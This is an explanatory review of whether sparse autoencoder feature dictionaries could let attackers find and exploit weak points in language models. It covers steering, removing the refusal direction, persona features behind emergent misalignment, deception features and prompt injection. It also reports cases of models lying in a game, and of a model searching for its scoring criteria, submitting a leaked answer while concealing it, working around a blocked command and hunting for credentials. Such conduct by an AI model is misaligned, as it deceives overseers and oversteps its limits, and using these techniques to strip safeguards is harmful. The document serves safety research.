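# Sparse autoencoder feature dictionaries as maps of a model's exploitable behaviors

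## What is a feature dictionary, and how could an attacker use one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a few active entries from a long list. Researchers call the entries features and the list a dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as French text or recipes, and a dictionary usually comes with a short label for each feature. Most people who build dictionaries work in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and want to understand and repair models.

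Companies train their models to decline harmful requests, a behavior called refusal, but users keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get a model to comply anyway. Much of that search is trial and error, done without looking inside the model. If a dictionary lists what a model can represent, an attacker with a copy of the model could in principle read the list, pick out the entries where the model is weak, and look for text that activates them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists open problems that its dictionaries might help with, including both detecting or fixing jailbreaks and finding new ones.

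### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Activations change with every token, unlike weights, which are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

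A single position in the list of 4,096 numbers often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis about the cause, superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap.

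A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because the concepts' directions need not be at exact right angles. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for enormously more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps cause little confusion if only a few concepts are active at any token (a recipe seldom involves chess). However, the activations are harder to interpret because the concepts no longer line up with the individual numbers. An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions.

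### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, with n numbers, into a code f(x) with M numbers, where M is much larger than n. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec. The function σ sets most of the numbers in the code to zero. Each feature is a direction in the model's activation space, given by a column of W_dec. The corresponding number in the code is how strongly that feature is active on the token.

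Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second counts the nonzero entries in the code, and λ sets the penalty for each. Both terms are necessary. Without the second, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly without helping to explain any of them.

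SAEs differ in how they enforce sparsity. Early ones penalized the sum of the entries' sizes instead of their number, which is easier to optimize but shrinks entries that should stay large. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE, the type Lieberum and colleagues trained, learns a separate threshold for each feature and zeroes any entry below it, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

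In a toy example, activations have three numbers and the dictionary has five features, each with a direction of length one. For simplicity, there are no bias vectors, and the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction (how far the activation points along it) and keeps the two largest results. The activation x = (2.0, 0.9, 1.3) comes from a recipe in French.

| Feature | Direction | Response to x | Kept |
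|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | yes |
| French | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.58 | yes |
| Weather | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.06 | no |
| Chess | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.48 | no |
| Trains | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.82 | no |

The decoder then multiplies each of the two remaining directions by its response and adds the results: 2.00 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.58 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.00, 0.95, 1.26). This is close to the original x, with a squared error of 0.0036 compared to x's squared length of 6.5.

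The chess feature is weakly active even though nothing in the text concerns chess. Five directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, and the chess direction leans toward cooking, so strong cooking activity produces a weak false reading for chess. Keeping only the largest entries removes such false readings, which is why the code should be sparse.

Real dictionaries are much larger and rebuild activations less accurately. The ones for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 features per layer and keep 50 or 100 of them at each token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a set of widely used dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B leaves roughly 32 to 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

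### Where the labels come from

Training doesn't label the directions it produces. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and ask a language model what they have in common. The answer becomes the label, which many projects then test. Pochinkov and Darmawan's *SONAR SAEs*, a set of labels for a network that encodes whole sentences, describes a simple version of this process. A language model is given the ten sentences that activate a feature most and writes a description. The same model is then given twelve shuffled sentences, four strong activators and eight chosen at random, and picks those that fit the description. McDougall and colleagues score the labels for Google's newer dictionaries in much the same way.

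A label that passes such a test describes the text that activates a feature, but it may not describe how the feature affects the model's output, which is what an attacker would care about. The label can also be wrong about text that activates the feature more weakly, because it is based only on the strongest examples.

One can also find a feature without labels. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrastive method, which compares examples that show some property with examples that lack it and picks out the features whose average activity differs most between the two groups. This works well for a property that one can already specify, such as classical as opposed to modern Chinese, but someone who can assemble the examples already knows about the behavior. To discover weak points that nobody has thought of, an attacker would have to rely on the labels or inspect features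 one by one. Inspecting them is not very practical, because Google's first set of dictionaries contains more than 30 million features, and a single reader spending five seconds on each would need almost five years without a break. In practice, one searches the labels by keyword or has a model read them, so any mistakes in the labels carry over into the results.

Developers who use SAEs for safety work tend to start from a behavior and look for the features involved. *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team typically begins with a transcript of worrying model behavior and checks which features were active in it. Even this is laborious, because a short transcript can yield anywhere from thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice.

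### Steering

A feature is a direction, so anyone with access to a model's activations can push them along it while the model runs. This is steering, and the usual formula is a single addition:

h′ = h + αd

where h is the activation, d is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The model then carries on computing from h′ as if nothing had happened. In the toy case, adding twice the French direction moves x to (2.0, 2.1, 2.9). The French response rises from 1.58 to 3.58 and cooking stays at 2.00, but chess falls from 0.48 to −0.48, because its direction overlaps with the French one. Steering along one feature disturbs its neighbors.

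Published demonstrations are often harmless. Deng and colleagues had a Qwen3 model continue a story in modern Chinese, amplified a feature for classical Chinese, and got a continuation in the classical style. In another case, suppressing a Chinese-language feature stopped the model from repeatedly slipping Chinese into an English answer. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, asked Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy while amplifying a feature for pirate speech. The answers picked up a few pirate touches, then switched to the style completely. Stronger amplification introduced factual errors, with distances given in nautical units, until every factual claim was wrong. The language model grading the answers still gave high marks because its instructions covered coherence and pirate speech but not accuracy. Strong steering can produce the intended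 behavior while damaging much else, and an automatic grader may not detect the damage.

The main limitation of steering for an attacker is that it requires access to the model's internals, which a customer typing into a chat window does not have.

### Which dictionaries exist

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, the first comprehensive public suite of SAEs, for its open Gemma 2 models, with more than 400 SAEs in the main release. *Llama Scope* (2024) followed with 256 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma Scope 2 came in December 2025. According to the developers' post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it covers every layer of ten models, made up of five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a raw and a chat version. The post also says that fundamental SAE research is now a lower priority for the team. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope appeared in May 2026. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*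 (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate Alibaba group, describes a smaller suite trained on the chat versions of Qwen3 and announces its release.

| Suite | Models | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 32,000 to 128,000 |
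| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 16,000 or 65,000 |

Refusal comes mostly from the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. An attacker would therefore prefer a dictionary for a model's chat version, such as He and colleagues offer. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope, however, are raw versions.

The interpretability company Goodfire instead trained dictionaries on chat data for two Llama models, including the fairly large Llama 3.3 70B, and later published the SAEs. Many smaller releases have followed. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, listed SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, among others. Its pages for Qwen-Scope let any visitor browse features and search their labels.

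Building a full suite takes a lot of computing power and storage. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) put the computing power at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. For the successor suite, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters.

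These totals overstate what an attacker would have to spend, because they cover every layer at several sizes and sparsity levels. An attacker with one purpose might need only a single layer. Lieberum et al. report that eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features. At that rate, the 8 billion tokens they used for an SAE of this size take about a day, not counting the time to collect the activations. He et al. trained their whole suite on 14 GPUs. Collecting activations from a very large model is harder, but Goodfire has described gathering 3 billion overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. So cost probably rules out few attackers other than casual ones.

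### Three kinds of access

What an attacker could do with a dictionary depends a good deal on how they come to have one.

Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model, and for many such models a labelled dictionary as well. Qwen-Scope's developers acknowledge that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. Their terms forbid such use, but that will not stop someone who downloads the files anonymously. Goodfire instead filtered its dictionaries. The model page for its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary states that the company removed toxic features before release and that safety researchers may request them. McGrath and colleagues report that about 30% of features were removed for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, including dead features, which never activate. Filtering a dictionary does not change the model itself. Since the Llama weights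 and the chat data used for the dictionary are public, a determined person could train an unfiltered one.

McGrath and colleagues also argued in 2024 that open dictionaries for the leading open models did not meaningfully raise risks such as biological weapons, because the models were not capable enough. That argument is no longer very reassuring, because open models have improved a great deal since. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, as generally ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on benchmarks published by its developer, Moonshot, which planned to release the weights.

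An attacker who steals a closed model's weights has no public dictionary to use with them, though the developer may have a private one. *Llama Scope* lists dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and up to 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, neither of which is public. The attacker would have to steal the dictionary too or train a new one, and then produce the labels.

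A hosted steering interface gives an attacker the least access. The user picks features from a menu and the provider runs the model, so the weights never leave the provider's machines. The provider can also withdraw a feature or close an account, but nobody can revoke a file that has been downloaded. Goodfire launched what it called the first such service, Ember, in 2024. In a safety statement, the company said it filtered out harmful features, monitored inputs and outputs, and considered requests from safety researchers for access to the filtered features. It also recommended steering as a way to "identify potential vulnerabilities" in models. According to a February 2026 note on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company has since deprecated its demo and its SAE API.

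Someone who holds the weights hardly needs a dictionary to misuse their own copy, because they can run the model without the owner's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. A dictionary could help more against the copy that the owner runs for customers. That copy has standing instructions, filters and monitoring, and outsiders can only send it text. An attacker might target it because it is connected to private data or other people's accounts, or because they lack the hardware to run a very large model for long. The owner can't see research done on a private copy, but might notice thousands of failed attempts on the customer copy.

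### Five conditions

Five things must be true for a dictionary to work as a map in this sense. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in for a safety failure, that a bank builds its customer assistant on an open model and does not want it to talk like a pirate. A prankster who has the same weights and a dictionary wants to make it talk like one.

1. Coverage: the dictionary has to contain the behavior. An SAE learns from the texts that its makers feed it, and pirate speech may have been too rare there to earn a feature, or may be spread over several.
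2. Correct label: the prankster has to be able to recognize the feature. If the label reads "nautical vocabulary", a search for pirates will miss it.
3. Causal effect: raising the feature has to change how the model talks. A feature might merely register that a text mentions pirates, without any influence on the style of the reply.
4. Reachability by text: some message that a customer could type has to activate the feature strongly enough. Steering can push activations to places where no ordinary text would take them.
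5. Transfer: the message has to work on the bank's own service, which may differ from the prankster's copy in its instructions and filters, and perhaps through additional training.

Each condition applies only to behaviors that met the earlier ones, so the losses multiply. If every step succeeded for 80% of the behaviors that reached it, about a third would survive all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is illustrative, and the true rates surely differ from step to step. A map that omits most of a model's exploitable behaviors can be enough for a prankster who wants one working message, but not for an attacker who wants to list the model's weak points or a defender who hopes to find them all first.

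## Which features for harm, deception, persona and instruction-following have been found?

Researchers have reported features for harm, deception, persona and instruction-following, in everything from small open models to large commercial ones. How useful these features would be as a map depends more on what each one does inside the model than on how many there are.

### Topic, recognition and control

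If the prankster searches the dictionary for "pirate", the results might include three kinds of feature. The first is a topic feature, which is active whenever the text is about pirates, even in a history of Caribbean shipping. The second is active on pirate speech, whoever the speaker is. The third controls the model's own behavior, so increasing its activation makes the assistant talk like a pirate. All three could have the same label, but only the third marks a weak point.

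A feature's label can't show whether the feature controls pirate speech or only recognizes it, because features of both kinds may be active on exactly the same text. A single feature can also do both. Researchers can find out by changing the feature and observing what the model does. Amplifying a topic feature tends to make the model bring up the topic, so they need to check whether the model talks like a pirate, not just whether it mentions pirates.

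### Harm

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that SAEs could work on a commercial model, eight months after the same Anthropic team had shown that they could work on a one-layer toy model. The team trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the smallest dictionary, 2% of features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million active features.

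Among these, the team found features for security flaws and backdoors in code, bias, lying, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and dangerous or criminal content. They report that manipulating such features changed the model's output.

The paper also uses harmless features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, to illustrate two requirements for showing that a label is right. The concept should reliably be present in the text when the feature is active, and changing the feature should produce related behavior. To check the first requirement, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). A feature can meet this requirement, which roughly corresponds to recognition, without meeting the second, which roughly corresponds to control.

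Many of the features are abstract. Templeton and colleagues describe features that respond both to code with a security flaw and to general discussion of security flaws. This is an impressive finding about what the model represents, but it makes the features harder to use as a map of its behavior. If a feature is active on both an insecure program and an article about insecure programs, its activity alone doesn't show that the model is about to write insecure code. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

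A later project, *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), searched for harm-related features much more systematically. It trained dictionaries for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, and described 1,758 safety-related features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. An earlier version of the paper (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reported 2,059.

They found the features with contrasting prompts. For each query on a theme, a language model wrote a twin that left out the theme and kept the rest of the wording as close as possible. If the theme were chocolate, a pair might be "Can I melt chocolate in a microwave?" and "Can I melt butter in a microwave?" The team made 10,000 such pairs for their four domains and computed two numbers for each feature:

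precision = (theme queries that activate it) / (all queries that activate it)

recall = (theme queries that activate it) / (all theme queries)

A feature active on 40 of 100 chocolate queries and 4 of their twins has a precision of 40/44, or 0.91, and a recall of 0.40. The 2025 version recommends a high threshold for precision and a low one for recall, because a feature may cover only part of a theme, such as chocolate cake.

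This procedure selects features by what is in the query, not by what the model does with it, so it should find mostly topics. The labels of the 309 features in the pornography domain support this, as they include platform names, web addresses, content tags and slang. A moderator could use such a list to tell what a message is about. The list is much less useful to an attacker, because a model can have detailed features for a subject and still handle every request about it properly.

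The labels are also fairly rough. The team scored each label by having a model predict from the label alone which parts of a query would activate the feature, then comparing the predictions with the real activity. The average correlation, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.33 for labels from DeepSeek-R1, the best of three labeling models, and 0.19 for labels from the weakest.

The number of safety features the team found depended heavily on how they set up the SAE. They trained five dictionaries on the same part of the same layer, changing only how many features each kept per token.

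| Features kept per token | Safety-related features found |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

Because the model was the same throughout, a total such as 1,758 measures how finely a particular dictionary divides up a subject, not how many dangerous spots the model has.

### Persona

The best evidence for features that control a model's behavior comes from studies of persona, the character a model adopts when it answers. These studies grew out of an accidental discovery in 2025, when Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a narrow set of examples) on code with security flaws also made it malicious on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

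In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a feature dictionary to look for the cause of this misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad code and on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each. They then asked the models 44 questions on other topics. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars proposed several crimes.

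The search for features had four steps:

1. Run GPT-4o and its fine-tuned copies on the 44 questions, and record how active each of the dictionary's 2.1 million features is.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Amplify each candidate in the original GPT-4o, and keep the ten that produce the most misaligned answers while no more than 10% of answers become incoherent. Check that suppressing these features makes the fine-tuned copies behave better.
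4. Only then, work out what the ten features respond to.

Before anyone interpreted the ten features, the team established that they control the model's behavior, so the choice of features did not depend on labels. We can therefore ask whether a person reading the labels would have picked the same ten.

An attacker searching feature descriptions for harm would probably miss most of these ten features. The search would likely find the strongest, labeled "toxic persona". Six others concern sarcasm, some only loosely, and the remaining three concern fiction or narration. An attacker might notice "sarcastic advice", because its description mentions reckless schemes, but would have little reason to examine "understatement", "scathing review" or "first person narrative". The individual words that activate these features wouldn't help much either, because many of the features track the manner of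 a long passage rather than particular expressions in it.

The toxic persona feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and amplifying it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. In the fields that Wang and colleagues examined, the feature's average rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

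The feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. A map of weak points would ideally reveal features like this one, since it controls bad conduct and ordinary text can activate it. However, people already knew about this type of jailbreak.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, had questions that elicited it and could grade it automatically, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that little else in the model had changed. When they instead ranked features only by activity on the fine-tuning examples, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. This narrows the search considerably, but someone would still have to recognize the important features from their descriptions or have a behavioral test ready.

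An attacker who holds a model's weights can make a misbehaving copy and run the same comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that the attacker may not even need the copy. It describes extracting a persona subspace (a small set of directions) before any harmful fine-tuning, and testing the subspace's effect against matched random controls.

#### Repeating the result in open models

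GPT-4o's weights and dictionary are private, so it matters whether the result holds for models that anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested four such models that have public dictionaries. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two copies rules out features that change merely because a model was trained on a particular subject, such as medicine. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers to 17 to 35% of unrelated questions, depending on the model and field, compared with fewer than 1% for those trained on good advice.

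They then took the 200 features per field that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most. Most were unrelated to good or bad conduct and concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens. They used the labels to pick about 30 candidates per model, looking for subjects such as manipulation, sarcasm or refusal, and steered each one.

| Model | Candidates | Candidates that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
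|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 24.6% |

The main result, that a few features can each make a well-behaved assistant malicious, holds up in every model. In three of the four models, the best feature made the assistant malicious more often than fine-tuning had. The particular features also seem fairly robust, since three of the four in Llama had already turned up in an earlier group's work with a different selection method.

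The study is also a rare test of how well a feature's label predicts its effect. Of the 126 candidates, 25 (20%) worked. The team also steered 50 features per model drawn at random from the same lists. In the three models for which they give averages, the best rate of misaligned answers was between 0.06% and 0.2% for a random feature and between 2.2% and 4.6% for a chosen one. The labels clearly helped, but four out of five features with a suspicious label did not work, even though all of them came from a shortlist already narrowed down by comparing models. Searching the labels of a whole dictionary would presumably have a lower success rate.

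How much fine-tuning strengthened a feature did not predict how strongly that feature steered the model. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to reverse it. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behavior across all three fields. Some of the features that best reversed misalignment were ones that fine-tuning had weakened. One of these was labeled "polite uncertainty markers", which does not obviously relate to safety, but amplifying it cut the misalignment rate in Gemma 2's medical version from 27.5% to 1.25%.

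To find the kind of text behind these features, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that had worked. The top documents included many stories about villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic blog posts. Training the models on these documents made 21 of 23 targeted features more active but did not produce coherent misconduct. The models mostly began to write like web pages. Training on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did produce coherent misconduct, in up to about 10% of Gemma 3's answers. Training can therefore make a feature more active without producing the associated behavior, at least when the training text doesn't resemble a conversation.

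The measurements are somewhat coarse. A language model graded 30 answers to each of eight questions, and critics have called this test unrealistic and sensitive to its thresholds. But these problems are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between chosen and random features.

### Deception

Persona features came to light because researchers started from conduct. Studies of deception have more often started from labels, with much less success.

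In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game based on a social deduction board game. The transcript gives the model a hidden role and makes winning its only goal. The other players ask which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though the number of runs per model varied from 2 to 30.

The team then checked whether features labeled as deception were active when the models lied. In Gemma 2, using Google's dictionaries, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive in most cases, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they used Goodfire's steering interface to adjust more than 100 features related to deception, but none of the adjustments stopped the model from lying about its role. Turning down features for bananas with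 the same method did keep the model from mentioning bananas.

The contrast fits the distinction between topic and conduct well. Turning down a topic feature removes the topic, but a model can lie about its role in a game without mentioning deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that lying is spread across many features. It could also be that the models processed the lie as a move in a game, using features for games or strategy. The samples are small and the team calls the results preliminary, so the study is better evidence against trusting deception labels than against the existence of deception features.

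A second experiment in the same paper did not use labels. Across 149 prompts about insider trading, the pattern of activity in Llama's features separated cases where the model made the illegal trade from cases where it refused. But the features that differed most concerned market regulation, financial transactions, trading code and quantities in structured data, so they may reflect differences in topic rather than any tendency to deceive.

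Other work confirms that dictionaries carry some information about lying. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares activity under truthful and deceptive instructions, and finds a few features that are almost always on for one and off for the other. But the two instructions are different texts, so such a feature might only respond to the request for a lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports on lie detectors trained on Gemma 2 27B, some using SAE features and some using the model's ordinary activations. The SAE versions did slightly worse or equally well on most datasets, so the dictionary preserved the signal but didn't make it easier to find.

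The strongest evidence that labeled deception features can track real misconduct comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes using a private SAE to monitor the model during training. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for concepts such as deception and unsafe behavior, and used them to pick out the matching features. Anthropic then flagged transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active. The pipeline had to discard groups of flagged transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character acted it out.

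In one of the remaining transcripts, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. Separately, Anthropic used the SAE to study misconduct in internal coding sessions. In one session, an early version of the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It accidentally retrieved the answer with an overly broad search, and no worrying features were active when it wrote that search. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious, and features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation became active as it did so. In another case, secrecy features were active while the model wrote a workaround for a blocked command, although the text didn't mention secrecy.

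These features appear to respond to what the model is doing and not just to the words in the text, which is more than DeLeeuw and colleagues found. The difference may come from the dictionary, which Anthropic trained on a version of the model from late in its training, or from the setting, since the misconduct arose during practical tasks and not in a game. Selection also contributes to the difference. The feature monitor found the search for scoring criteria, and it can't find lies that don't activate its features. Anthropic chose the two coding sessions as examples. These cases show that deception features sometimes respond to deception, but not how often they miss it.

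In Anthropic's steering experiments, amplifying a feature related to harm sometimes reduced the harmful behavior. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code strongly reduced this behavior, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced it, because the idea never came up and the model went about the task by ordinary means. In other settings, moderate amplification increased the misconduct and stronger amplification reduced it.

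Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature carries both the idea of a forbidden act and a sense that the act is bad. A little of it brings the idea to mind, and a lot of it triggers the model's objections. If so, even a correct label on a feature that does control conduct leaves out something an attacker needs to know, namely which way to push. (The next section takes up how reliable such steering experiments are.)

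In a later study, *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) did find features that control something close to deception. They used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the output of part of a layer from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word with an instruction to keep it hidden, had a user ask for it, and traced which features contributed to the answer. They kept only the 112 features that flipped the outcome when steered.

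Suppressing the ten most common of these features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Amplifying them made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it. Two features, one for confidentiality and one for obscuring information, produced much of the effect on their own.

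This doesn't really contradict DeLeeuw and colleagues. Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information because of an explicit instruction, which many people would call keeping a confidence. They also chose features that flipped the output and then tested them on the same kind of prompt, so some success was to be expected. Their comparison groups came from the same 112 features, so the results show that the top ten are stronger than the rest, but not how either group compares with arbitrary features. Still, like the work on personas, the study suggests that researchers are more likely to find features that control conduct when they select them by effect rather than by label alone.

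### Instruction-following

Models should normally follow instructions, but this becomes a weakness when the instructions come from someone with no right to give them. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions for an assistant to forward its user's email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A feature that controlled whether a model acts on such instructions would be valuable to an attacker.

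He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, looked for instruction features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries. They studied harmless tasks: translating a sentence, summarizing it, or including a given keyword. As in Safe-SAIL, they used pairs, in this case 800 texts with and without the instruction. Each feature j received a score:

C_j = (number of pairs in which j is active only with the instruction) / (number of pairs)

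When they used only one wording of an instruction, the result was specific to that sentence and hardly worked for a paraphrase. So they wrote each instruction in six ways, including in several languages, and looked for features that responded to all six.

The researchers tested control by leaving out the instruction and amplifying the features instead. For translation into French, amplifying the top feature alone never worked, even though the text that activated it was plainly about translation. Amplifying fewer than five features had almost no effect. Amplifying the top 15 together worked best, and adding more made the results worse. Even an instruction this simple evidently can't be controlled through a single feature in these dictionaries, so someone reading the list would need to find the right combination.

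In the best result, which used 15 features, about 25% of outputs followed the instruction strictly and about 70% followed it loosely. The loose figure overstates success because it can include outputs that mention the task without doing it, such as a garbled English sentence containing the words "French translation".

Steering also worked well only at the model's last layer, just before it outputs its next word. One layer earlier, the loose success rate fell from 64% to 33%, and at still earlier layers the model tended to repeat itself. The most relevant features at the last layer directly make words such as "French" and "Paris" more likely. Part of the effect therefore probably comes from pushing the model toward certain vocabulary rather than from whatever makes it follow an instruction.

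None of these experiments varied the source of the instruction. The features activate based on what an instruction asks for, so a request for a French translation would presumably activate the same features whether it came from the user or from hidden text on a web page. A feature would identify the weakness behind prompt injection only if it affected whether the model treats a piece of text as an instruction to follow.

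## Does changing a safety-related feature change what the model does?

Changing a safety-related feature often changes a model's behavior, but the size of the effect varies widely, and some features that look important have no effect. Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction can disrupt its behavior, so a good experiment includes a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention with random directions or features.

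### The refusal direction

The best-known experiment of this kind did not use an SAE. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

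This gives one candidate for each layer and for each of the last few token positions. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests, and called it the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation h, they subtracted the part of h that points along it:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one. Removing the French direction from the toy recipe activation (2.0, 0.9, 1.3) in the same way gives (2.0, −0.05, 0.04). The French response falls to zero and cooking stays at 2.00, but chess, which overlaps with French, rises from 0.48 to 1.24.

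Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the refusal direction at every layer and token made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, one Gemma model refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Someone who holds a model's weights can therefore switch off much of its refusal with a few hundred example requests and no dictionary. A dictionary might add an account of how refusal is put together, which could suggest what kinds of text interfere with it.

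The single-direction account left some refusals unexplained from the start. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful test requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but with only 22.6% under its default system prompt. Something other than that direction was evidently still producing refusals.

### More than one direction

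A later study, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that refusal spans a cone of directions, any of which can control it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. Harmfulness can be read at the user's instruction, and refusal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

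Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of noncompliance, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete requests, and of requests that assumed the model had a body. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

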